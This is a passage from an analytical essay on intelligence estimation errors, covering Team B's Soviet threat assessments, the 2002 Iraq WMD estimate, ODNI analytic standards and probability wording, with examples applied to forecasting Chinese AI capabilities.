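Team B also used its Backfire forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions. It argued that 500 Backfires, together with another new bomber, would be more than the Soviets needed for nearby targets, so some were probably meant for America. That argument fails because the forecast was wrong. The team did record contrary evidence, including the small Soviet tanker fleet and how little refuelling practice analysts had seen.

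Team B's claims about Soviet missile accuracy mattered most, because they affected estimates of whether the Soviets could destroy America's Minuteman missiles in their silos. Against a silo, halving a warhead's typical miss distance does roughly as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful, so a modest error in estimating accuracy produces a large error in estimating the threat.

The agencies had underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, so Team B had some reason to challenge them. But Team B overestimated the accuracy of the two main new Soviet missiles, and from 1977 to 1980 the agencies did too. According to Garthoff, the agencies were reacting to unexpectedly good Soviet tests, not to Team B. In 1978 they expected Minuteman missiles to be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, and politicians began to warn of a "window of vulnerability". By the mid-1980s the agencies had moved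 the date to the early 1990s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that American estimates had substantially overstated the missiles' accuracy and the strength of Soviet silos, and that the Soviets could not have carried out a successful first strike.

### The system nobody had found

American missile submarines were safe because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. In 1975 the agencies judged that the Soviets had little potential to solve this problem within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on ways of detecting submarines without sound, such as magnetic sensors, and that American analysts understood some of these methods poorly. Given that effort, the team wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might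 already have one in service.

The large research effort was a fair reason to think a system more likely, and the failure to find one was a reason to think it less likely. The failure was weak evidence if collectors could see little, as with Soviet launch sites before 1961. Suppose the research alone justified a 40 percent chance that a system was in service. If collectors had an even chance of noticing it and found nothing, the probability should fall to 25 percent. If they had a one-in-ten chance, it should fall to about 37 percent. If they had no chance, it should stay at 40 percent, but finding nothing can never raise it.

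Team B had a stronger case when it complained that the agencies were too sure of themselves, because they had made an unusually firm ten-year forecast about technology they admitted knowing little about. The team sensibly called for a full review by neutral scientists. But the threat never appeared, and in 1981 the CIA still judged that Soviet forces could not locate submarines in the open ocean.

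### What the Soviets wanted

Team B's central claim was that Soviet leaders sought superiority in every kind of military force, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might feel strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. The team warned that the danger could peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Later evidence goes mostly against Team B's estimate. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that by the late 1960s the Soviets accepted that nuclear forces had a deterrent role, and that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. Soviet officers who studied satellite photographs of American missile silos thought the silos were poorly protected and too close together, and concluded that the Americans must intend to strike first.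 Each side took the other's military choices as signs of aggression.

Team B had also made its view of Soviet aims hard to disprove. It wrote that any shift in spending after an arms agreement "almost certainly" reflected decisions that the Soviets might well have made anyway, so Soviet restraint could not count against that view.

### The 1989 review

In April 1989 the CIA compared its past forecasts of Soviet long-range nuclear forces with what the Soviets had built. It found that every estimate published from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975, for example, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would replace over 90 percent of their missiles and bombers by 1985, but the actual figure was under 60 percent.

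The reviewers also checked forecasts of when 17 weapons would enter service. Ten forecasts were too early, six were accurate and one was too late. If early and late errors were equally likely, the chance of at least ten of the eleven misses being early would be about 1 in 170. That figure is a rough guide because the forecasts shared assumptions, but it suggests bias. Even the agencies' low projections were too high. The reviewers blamed a poor understanding of Soviet military needs, Soviet programmes slowed to fit arms control limits, and technical problems. Analysts had also used the missile build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment, but the Soviets never matched that pace again.

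The 1974 and 1975 estimates, which the advisory board had criticised as complacent, therefore already overstated Soviet modernisation. The board and Team B were correcting for the underestimates of the 1960s, although by then the estimates were erring in the opposite direction.

The agencies did better on other measures. In the 1970s they accurately forecast the total number of Soviet missiles and bombers, because arms agreements fixed that number. Their ranges for the number of warheads were also right through 1977, but in the mid-1970s this was partly luck. They had forecast only about half the warheads that each submarine missile would carry, which offset their error on modernisation, so neither mistake showed in the warhead total.

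### The case for Team B

Team B's supporters say it exposed mirror-imaging. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits it with this and argues that American assessments of adversaries have some of the same faults today. The criticism had substance. The agencies wrote in a 1972 estimate that Soviet leaders "would no doubt prefer" to move scarce resources to civilian uses, but Team B found no evidence for this in the estimates. The agencies had also expected the Soviets to cut their medium bombers and tankers from almost 900 in 1964 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but there were still 650 in 1976.

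The Soviet build-up was real too. The Soviets added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, although Garthoff points out that the United States had added 1,060 in the preceding five years. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that as Soviet forces grew, the agencies kept revising their judgment of Soviet aims but stayed one step behind.

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, objected that critics attacked the team's motives without asking whether its main conclusion was correct. Some critics had reason to ask about motives. Garthoff writes that members of the board were then helping to organise a campaign against arms talks with Moscow. But Pipes was right that a person's motive does not make a claim false. The Senate committee had declined to judge which side was correct, and Moynihan proposed a fair test, which was to compare how well each had predicted events. Team B fails that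 test on the weapons in the table.

In Garthoff's view, the team had little direct effect on the official estimates, apart from making the CIA more cautious about Soviet aims. Its effect on public debate was probably larger. Its conclusions leaked to the press in December 1976, in a garbled and one-sided form according to the Senate committee. By February 1978, Moynihan thought its view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability". Senator Gary Hart feared that this sort of worst-case analysis would become the mainstay of the estimates. He wanted the director to report both what an adversary might do and what it probably would do.

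### The doubled defence budget

In 1976 the CIA also roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, which it had previously put at 6 to 8 percent of national output. The new evidence included testimony from a source who had seen the 1970 Soviet military budget.

Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, explains how the CIA estimated Soviet military spending. Analysts counted tanks, aircraft and soldiers, estimated what each cost, and multiplied. The total could rise because there were more tanks or because each tank cost more. The 1976 estimate rose mostly because of higher estimated costs, and Soviet forces were about as strong as the CIA had already thought.

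Many people nevertheless took the new figure as a sign of a larger threat. It supported one of Team B's arguments, that Soviet leaders would accept a heavy burden to keep their forces. But it also meant that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than analysts had assumed, and that further military growth would strain the economy more. Team B drew only the alarming conclusion, and wrote that the civilian economy was unlikely to constrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future. According to Garthoff, Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and they did not raise it for the next nine years. Estimates of AI spending can mislead in the same way, since a Chinese lab that pays double for smuggled chips spends more without having more computing power.

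### Designing a challenge panel

One episode cannot show whether outside panels generally improve estimates, and experiments on other analytic techniques are better evidence of what helps. But Team B's faults suggest some rules.

A body that commissions an outside panel should not fill it with people who already share its complaint. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supported outside reviews but wanted the panels to be broadly representative. If officials prefer advocates, they should appoint them on both sides and label them as advocates.

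The panel and the official analysts should also have the same evidence and enough time to study it. Moynihan described Team B as having full access, but the team wrote in its section on submarine detection that it lacked the intelligence gathered since 1974, much of which the Navy kept under strict control. The team had at most twelve weeks and admitted this was too short. A panel reviewing an estimate of China's AI capabilities would need the unpublished test results and chip data behind it, not only the conclusions.

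Both sides should give probabilities for events that others can later check. Team B spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to the current one. Its warning that the Soviets "may well expect" to achieve superiority cannot be scored the way a forecast of bomber numbers can. Suppose Team B had put a 70 percent chance on more than 400 Backfires by early 1984, and the agencies had said 20 percent. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Because the Soviets did not have more than 400, Team B would have scored 0.49 and the agencies 0.04. The 1989 reviewers advised the agencies to publish such a record every year and to look back over ten years of forecasts, because small yearly adjustments can hide a lasting error.

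A panel that argues the estimate is too low needs a counterpart that argues it is too high. In 1976 such a panel might have pointed to arms control limits, technical trouble and a strained economy, all of which did slow the Soviets down. Garthoff wished for a more imaginative "Team C". Both panels should meet on a fixed schedule. If officials call a review only when they dislike an estimate, the review will tend to push it in the direction they already favor.

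## Iraq's weapons: missed before 1991, overstated in 2002

American agencies made opposite errors about Iraq's weapons twelve years apart, and the first error helped to cause the second. In 1990 they thought Iraq was years away from a nuclear bomb, but it was much closer. In October 2002 they wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them also wrongly thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

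### The surprise of 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. They uncovered a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had described. According to the CIA's public paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium at once. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had also begun a crash effort to divert highly enriched uranium from its foreign-supplied reactors, but the war cut it short.

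The programme was broad but unfinished. Iraqi engineers had tried to build gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind a bomb needs. With German help they had built two with carbon-fibre rotors, and one of them worked, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

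After the inspectors' discovery, many American analysts assumed that Iraq had more than they could see. They could have concluded instead that their sources in Iraq were poor, so that finding nothing meant little in either direction. By 2002 the agencies had "high confidence" that they were failing to detect portions of Iraq's weapons programmes, according to the key judgments in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

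Iraq had given them some reason to think so. Lord Butler, who led the British inquiry, said in a statement in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements* (2004) that British estimates of Iraq's capabilities had been falling until the mid-1990s, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq declared programmes it had been hiding.

### Firmer judgments from weaker evidence

The UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. American agencies had relied on them heavily, and afterwards did not have a single human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. They turned to satellite photographs, scraps of information about purchases, and Iraqis who had left the country. Yet their judgments about biological weapons became firmer:

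- In February 1999 they thought production was largely dormant, although Iraq could restart it within days.
- In December 2000 they wrote in one paper that Iraq had "continued and expanded" its programme, but admitted in another that they could not confirm any production and that the main evidence came from a single source.
- In October 2002 they wrote: "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons."

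Analysts handled smallpox in a similar way. In December 2001 they put the chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox at 40 to 60 percent, and rated the quality of their information "poor". The key judgments of October 2002 again put the chance at even but left out the warning about the evidence.

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate was the first devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Senators asked for it in September, while Congress was debating war. Such work normally takes months, but the drafters finished in about three weeks, mostly by assembling passages from earlier papers. They skipped the usual outside review, and a senior official later told Senate staff that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus". The Senate committee thought more time would have corrected small errors but not the main ones.

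The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They did not explain what these levels meant, according to a research paper released by ODNI (2024).

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department, whose staff included the government's centrifuge experts, thought they probably were not. The tube walls were about three times too thick, and nobody had ever run an enrichment plant with rotors of that size and material.

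The tubes could have had a more ordinary use in artillery rockets. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors about a rocket made from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. CIA analysts left that rocket out of their chart comparing the tubes with centrifuge designs. They also gave the wall thickness of one design, by the engineer Gernot Zippe, as up to 2.8 millimetres, but Zippe told the Energy Department that the walls were no more than 1 millimetre thick.

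CIA analysts argued that Iraq would not hide an innocent purchase of aluminium tubes. But UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing any military goods, so it had to hide a purchase for rockets too. Secrecy was about equally likely whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, so it could not show which. The analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, when they should have asked which use explained the evidence better. The method of analysing competing hypotheses is meant to make analysts ask that question.

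Some of the tests were designed to confirm the CIA's view. When Senate staff asked why the CIA had not invited the Energy Department to help spin the tubes, an analyst replied that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". Outside contractors reviewed the question in one day, using only material the CIA gave them.

The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and dissented from the whole nuclear judgment. It wrote that Iraq "may be" renewing its bomb programme but that the evidence was inadequate, so it declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon. The Energy Department dissented only on the tubes and agreed with the CIA that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

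International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and investigated the tubes. They found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. They also found many unused tubes that had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq now wanted tubes with a protective coating. The CIA rejected the inspectors' conclusion that the new tubes were for rockets and suggested that Iraq was fooling them.

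### Curveball and layering

Most of the detail about biological weapons came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked on a project to build seven mobile plants for making biological agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on its reports, and the Senate committee received 112 of them. Many reports can seem to confirm one another even when they all come from the same person. A State Department analyst told Senate staff that without Curveball one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive to build mobile plants and was trying to buy suitable parts.

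The presidential commission on the failure, which reported in 2005, concluded that Curveball had made up his story. Some CIA officers had doubted him before the war, but intelligence leaders did not pass those doubts to Secretary of State Colin Powell while he was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations. The agencies also used reports from a second source whom they had already identified as a fabricator, because they had no rule requiring anyone to recall bad reports.

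The Senate committee also criticized what it called "layering", in which analysts build a judgment on earlier judgments without carrying forward their uncertainty. In its clearest example, analysts thought that the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied largely on that judgment to conclude that Iraq had resumed production and had stockpiled up to 500 tonnes, much of it in the last year.

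Such a chain can make a conclusion look more certain than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 60 percent chance that the truck marked weapons activity. If it did, there was a 70 percent chance that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and if it was, a 70 percent chance that it had resumed production. The chance that all three were true is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 percent. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 70 percent. The true probability of renewed production could be higher than 29 percent if there is evidence for it other than the truck.

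Estimates of Chinese AI can go wrong in the same way. One analyst might infer smuggled chips from a shipping record, a second might infer a large training run from the chips, and a third might infer a secret model from the training run. Even if each inference is sensible, the secret model could still be unlikely to exist.

### How the caveats disappeared

On 4 October 2002, three days after finishing the secret estimate, the government published a shorter version. It kept most of the key judgments but left out many of the words that marked them as judgments. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country for the weapons. The table compares its findings with both versions.

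| Subject | Secret estimate | Public version | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it | No credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes | No substantial stocks |
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that all key parts of the programme are active and most are larger than before the Gulf War | The same, stated as fact | No stocks and no mobile plants |
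| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies say centrifuges; the Energy and State departments disagree | Most specialists say centrifuges; "some" say conventional weapons | Best explained by artillery rockets |

The key judgments at the front of the secret estimate already included the sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" without a caveat, as the public version did. CIA analysts later told Senate staff that it should have begun with "we assess" or "we judge". An official who read only the opening pages of the secret estimate would have missed some of the doubt in the body of the text.

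The agencies also altered the meaning by rewording and adding claims in the public version. In the secret version they wrote that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. In the public version they said Iraq's concealment was the reason such information was "yet to be uncovered", which implies that there was something to uncover. They also added the phrase "potentially against the US Homeland" to the judgment that Iraq could deliver biological agents.

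The officials involved gave Senate staff fairly innocent reasons. One had told the drafters to avoid "we" because the paper might appear without a named author. Others left out the names of the dissenting agencies so that Iraq would not learn which cover story Americans found believable. But drafters can drop "we" and still express doubt, as a 1998 public paper on Iraq did with words like "probably" and "apparently".

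Leaving out the agencies' names also hid how much expertise the dissenters had. In the secret estimate, "most agencies" included two that collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence from every source. The four agencies that do were split two against two over the tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq was probably developing a drone to spread biological agents. The Air Force, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, thought the drone's main role was reconnaissance, but the public version left out the Air Force's view altogether.

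### Butler's explanation

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, under the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's main intelligence assessments. Butler's inquiry found that the committee had warned officials how limited the intelligence was, and that the dossier left these warnings out. The inquiry also criticised the dossier's claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. The claim was unclear and came through a chain of sources that later looked doubtful.

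Butler's inquiry traced part of the problem to analysts over-reacting to earlier errors. This created a risk that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", would become the "prevailing wisdom", according to an extract from the report published by Global Policy Forum. An analyst who remembers missing a weapon reports the worst case with a warning. Colleagues repeat the figure without the warning, and later analysts start from it, without anyone having decided that the worst case is the likely one.

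This fits the American record too, since the agencies cited their earlier underestimates of Iraq in the introduction to the 2002 estimate. It also explains why new evidence changed few minds. In early 2003 inspectors were finding almost nothing, and Butler was surprised that nobody in Britain re-examined the intelligence. American analysts attributed the lack of finds to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

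The inquiries disagreed on some points. The Butler inquiry found that, based on the intelligence, reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were well founded, while the State Department's analysts had called such claims "highly dubious".

### Was it a reasonable mistake?

Political pressure is the most common alternative explanation. *Intelligence Failures* (2004), an article drawn from the Carnegie Endowment's own study of the Iraq intelligence, argued that the sudden shift in the October estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The Senate committee and the presidential commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. Both relied a good deal on what analysts told them, and people may not notice, or admit, that they are anticipating what their superiors want. Still, the agencies had begun raising their biological weapons estimate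 in 2000, before the Bush administration took office, and Curveball's reports explain much of that rise.

*Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (2003) defended the estimate as consistent with many years of earlier judgments. Many of those judgments had been built on one another rather than on fresh evidence, so their consistency was not a strong defence.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made a better defence in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, arguing that the central judgment was wrong but reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors, and it was hard to see why he would accept years of sanctions if he had nothing left to hide. Better methods would probably have led analysts to the same conclusion, but with much less certainty. Jervis also thought the official inquiries were too quick to infer bad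 analysis from a wrong answer.

The presidential commission agreed that the starting hypothesis was reasonable, but thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth. Jervis seems right about chemical and biological weapons, since no agency disputed that Iraq had them. He is less convincing on the nuclear programme, because State Department analysts declined to conclude from the same evidence that Iraq was rebuilding it.

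Expressing less certainty would have mattered even if the conclusion had stayed the same. If the agencies had put a 70 percent chance on Iraq having chemical weapons, their Brier score would have been 0.49, against 0.90 for a forecast of 95 percent (lower is better). Officials would also have known that there was a 30 percent chance of finding none, which was a reason to give the inspectors more time. After the failure, Congress required agencies by law to express their uncertainty properly, and a later directive set out how.

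## The American standards for analysis written after Iraq

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) traces the act to two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq estimate. The act requires reviewers to check whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". ODNI turned this requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and rewrote the directive, which applies to every American intelligence agency, in January 2015.

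### What analysts must do

ODNI sets five standards. Analysts must be objective, keep political considerations out of their judgments, deliver in time for officials to act, draw on all available intelligence, and follow nine "tradecraft" standards, which are rules of method:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments.
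4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show why the analysis matters to the officials who will use it.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether a judgment has changed since the last one.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use charts, maps and other visual material where they help.

To express likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, each with seven bands.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
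|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They can write that Iraq probably has chemical weapons and then, in a separate sentence, that their confidence is low because they have few sources. If they write "we assess with low confidence that Iraq probably has chemical weapons", a reader may blend the two into a vague impression of doubt.

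The probability bands are wide where it matters most for planning. An event with a 40 percent chance counts as "unlikely", and an official who reads only that word may stop preparing for it.

### The rules that bear on worst cases

Four of the tradecraft standards could have slowed the errors over Soviet and Iraqi weapons.

Under the rule on sources, analysts should describe what affects a source's credibility, including its access, motives and the possibility of deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most. Such a summary in October 2002 would have shown that most of the detail on Iraq's biological weapons came from one source, Curveball. The same check is useful for AI, where a dozen articles on a Chinese model's scores may all repeat one company's technical report.

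Analysts must state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills a gap in the evidence, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Under this rule, analysts in 1949 would have had to write that the mid-1953 date for a Soviet bomb assumed a shortage of uranium, and that a larger supply would bring the date forward. Where appropriate, analysts should also name evidence that would change the judgment, such as the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld in the Soviet case. But the rule only helps with assumptions that analysts notice they are making.

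Planning cases belong under the rule on alternatives, which states that analysts should address "factors such as associated assumptions, likelihood, or implications". Because of the "or", analysts can describe a frightening alternative and its consequences without giving its probability, and readers can then mistake a planning case for an estimate.

Finally, analysts must state whether a major judgment is new, changed or consistent with earlier ones, and what information or reasoning led to it. If this rule had applied between 1999 and 2002, they would have had to explain why they went from calling biological weapons production "largely dormant" to stating that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The rule is weaker when a judgment stays the same, because analysts can truthfully report that they agree with earlier judgments even if those rested on little fresh evidence, as much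 of the Iraq estimate did.

The directive also guards against excessive caution. Analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and they should state likelihood and timing clearly enough for others to check their judgments later.

### What "probably" means to the people who read it

The likelihood table grew out of an argument that began in March 1951, when American agencies judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

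Kent drew up a scale with five steps, from "almost certainly not" at about 7 percent to "almost certain" at about 93 percent. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Colleagues he called "poets" resisted. They believed that a writer could convey only a general sense of such judgments and that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Kent gave up trying to get the whole intelligence community to adopt the scale.

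He also noticed that "could" sometimes meant that an event was possible and sometimes described only a capability, as in a statement that the Soviets could build a certain radar although there was no evidence that they were doing so. Readers did not distinguish the two uses. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to 41 expressions. In both groups the most common answer for "could" was 50 percent. When the agencies wrote in 1957 that the Soviets "could probably" have 500 missiles within a few years, many officials would therefore have read a statement about production capacity as at least an even chance that the Soviets would have the missiles.

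Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met that standard. Analysts most often put it at 75 percent and policy officers at 70, and about nine in ten of each group gave answers close to their group's figure. "Possibly" did not meet the standard, and neither did "serious possibility", on which only about half agreed. Policy officers usually gave lower odds than analysts, but their most common answer for "serious possibility" was 70 percent, against 60 for the analysts. So vague wording can make a threat look smaller or larger, and the writer cannot predict which. Wark ran the survey informally and warned that supervisors or colleagues may have influenced some answers.

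### The percentage trial of 1976

Some officials wanted likelihoods expressed in numbers instead of words. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, tried this in January 1976. The main pressure came from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who was tired of phrases like "it is believed". Analysts added to their judgments a percentage for likelihood and a letter (A, B or C) for their confidence in the sources.

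The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which they thought made the judgments more credible, but few liked the letters. Because only 17 percent replied, the survey may have over-represented enthusiasts. In July 1976 the DIA extended percentages to all major judgments in one of its main series of reports and dropped the letters.

The DIA's use of percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons it ended was that Ellsworth and other supporters left. Some analysts also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. One participant recalled poor training and no consistent record of which judgments came true. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether a 70 percent from the DIA meant anything more than "probably". Later forecasting tournaments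 kept such records, which showed that precise numbers do carry information.

### Confidence levels that nobody defined

After Iraq, the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that writes the agencies' joint assessments, began explaining its terms in each estimate. According to Marchio, high confidence generally meant that the information was of high quality or that the question allowed a solid judgment. The Council also explained that it used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. A planning case would often fit that description, but the phrase doesn't give a probability.

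In an internal critique written in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University complained that the 2007 directive had required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them stressed the quality of sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The researchers noticed that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. After senior officials complained of confusion, ODNI told analysts in 2013 to separate likelihood from confidence and put the rule in the 2015 directive, but the researchers found that the confusion continued.

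They also thought there was a deeper problem, since the same evidence determines both ratings. They called it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then claim low confidence. An analyst with poor evidence has no grounds to be almost certain. They offered four options (better guidance, a more rigorous concept, a replacement, or no change) and asked readers to choose.

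Confidence would still be useful if it described how far new evidence might move an estimate. Suppose two analysts each put a 70 percent chance on a judgment and are waiting for the same test result. The first expects the result to move the estimate to 65 or 75 percent, with equal chances. The second expects it to move to 45 or 95 percent, also with equal chances. Both pairs average 70 percent, but an official who can wait for the result has much more reason to do so in the second case.

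### Whether analysts follow the rules

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used the official scale. Analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without consulting it, and delivered much of their best work by email and phone. The former analyst wants four bands instead of seven, arguing that people cannot judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. But "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points, and only the two extreme bands are that narrow. The proposal would also use "possible" for 30 to 50 percent, although Wark's respondents could not agree on what "possibly" meant. The complaint that analysts neglect the scale is stronger. If they write "likely" without thinking of 55 to 80 percent, the table misleads readers about what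 the word means.

ODNI checks finished work. Tim van Gelder, whose research group studied the checking method, says its raters score work on most of the tradecraft standards from poor to excellent. Two raters agree on a score and a third reviews it. The group found that single raters agreed poorly with one another, but that combining three independent ratings was reasonably reliable. The group's raters also felt drawn towards box-ticking, such as giving marks for a passage on assumptions whether or not it named the important ones. For accuracy, raters choose between "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how analysts phrased a judgment rather than whether it came true. An agency could therefore score well for years while its estimates were consistently too high, as the CIA's estimates of Soviet modernisation were from 1974 to 1986.

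Another former practitioner warns in The Cipher Brief that analysts could end up following the standards for show, and that polished graphics can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. A chart showing American and Chinese AI capabilities as two lines about to cross would do this if it gave no range of uncertainty for either line.

### One sentence about Chinese AI, rewritten

An estimate might contain a loose sentence such as "We assess with moderate confidence that China is likely to catch up with America in AI soon, and it could already be hiding a model that matches ours." The table gives a version that meets the standard, using invented figures.

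| Loose wording | Fault | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "We assess with moderate confidence that China is likely to" | Confidence and likelihood in one sentence; "China" could be anyone | "It is likely (about 65 percent) that a Chinese company will release a model" |
| "catch up with America in AI" | No measure, and no fixed target | "that matches the best American model on public release on 1 December 2026, on a named set of unpublished test questions," |
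| "soon" | Nobody can check it | "by 30 June 2027." |
| "moderate confidence" | No reason given | "Confidence in this judgment is low, because most of the evidence is scores that the companies published themselves." |
| (nothing) | Hidden assumption | "The figure is 70 percent if Chinese companies keep their access to foreign chips and 40 percent if they lose it. The chance that they keep it is about five in six." |
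| (nothing) | No comparison with the last estimate | "Six months ago the estimate was 50 percent. It rose because a recent Chinese model did better than expected." |
| "and it could already be hiding a model that matches ours" | "Could" may mean a capability or a likelihood | "It is very unlikely (about 10 percent) that a Chinese company already has an unreleased model this good. There is no direct evidence of one." |

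The 65 percent is the average of the two cases, weighted by their chances (5/6 × 70 + 1/6 × 40). An official who thinks new export controls will work can lower the five in six and see how much the estimate falls.

The new version is several times longer, and a busy official may quote only the part about the hidden model. Kent's office once faced this problem with tables of weapons that a rival might build from a future stockpile of nuclear material. Its staff called the figures planning assumptions, not estimates. They also overprinted each table in red with an instruction never to use it without the cautionary text, in case someone separated the two. Analysts estimating Chinese AI capabilities could likewise repeat "about 10 percent" wherever the hidden model appears, including in the summary and on any chart.

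### When the pressure comes from above

Good wording doesn't protect analysts from leaders who want a different answer. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua inside the United States. This undercut the Trump administration's argument for deporting suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, a commentary by a former CIA manager, describes what followed. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the council to revise the text so that opponents could not use it against Gabbard or the president. The council softened the language but kept the judgment. In May, within days of the revised version's release, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy.

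The administration said it was removing bias. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the two officials "Biden holdovers" and accused them of "politicizing intelligence". The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made the same case in February 2026, when the agency withdrew or substantially revised 19 past reports. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review agreed that these 19 fell short of the standards on method and political independence. The agency published redacted versions of three, which covered women in white extremist movements, gay and transgender activists in the Middle East, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

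This has some merit. The directive forbids analysis that serves a policy view, and analysts can have political biases. Lyngaas (2026) also points out in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the three reports came from three administrations, including Trump's first. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the withdrawals and complained that such reports "contain no intelligence".

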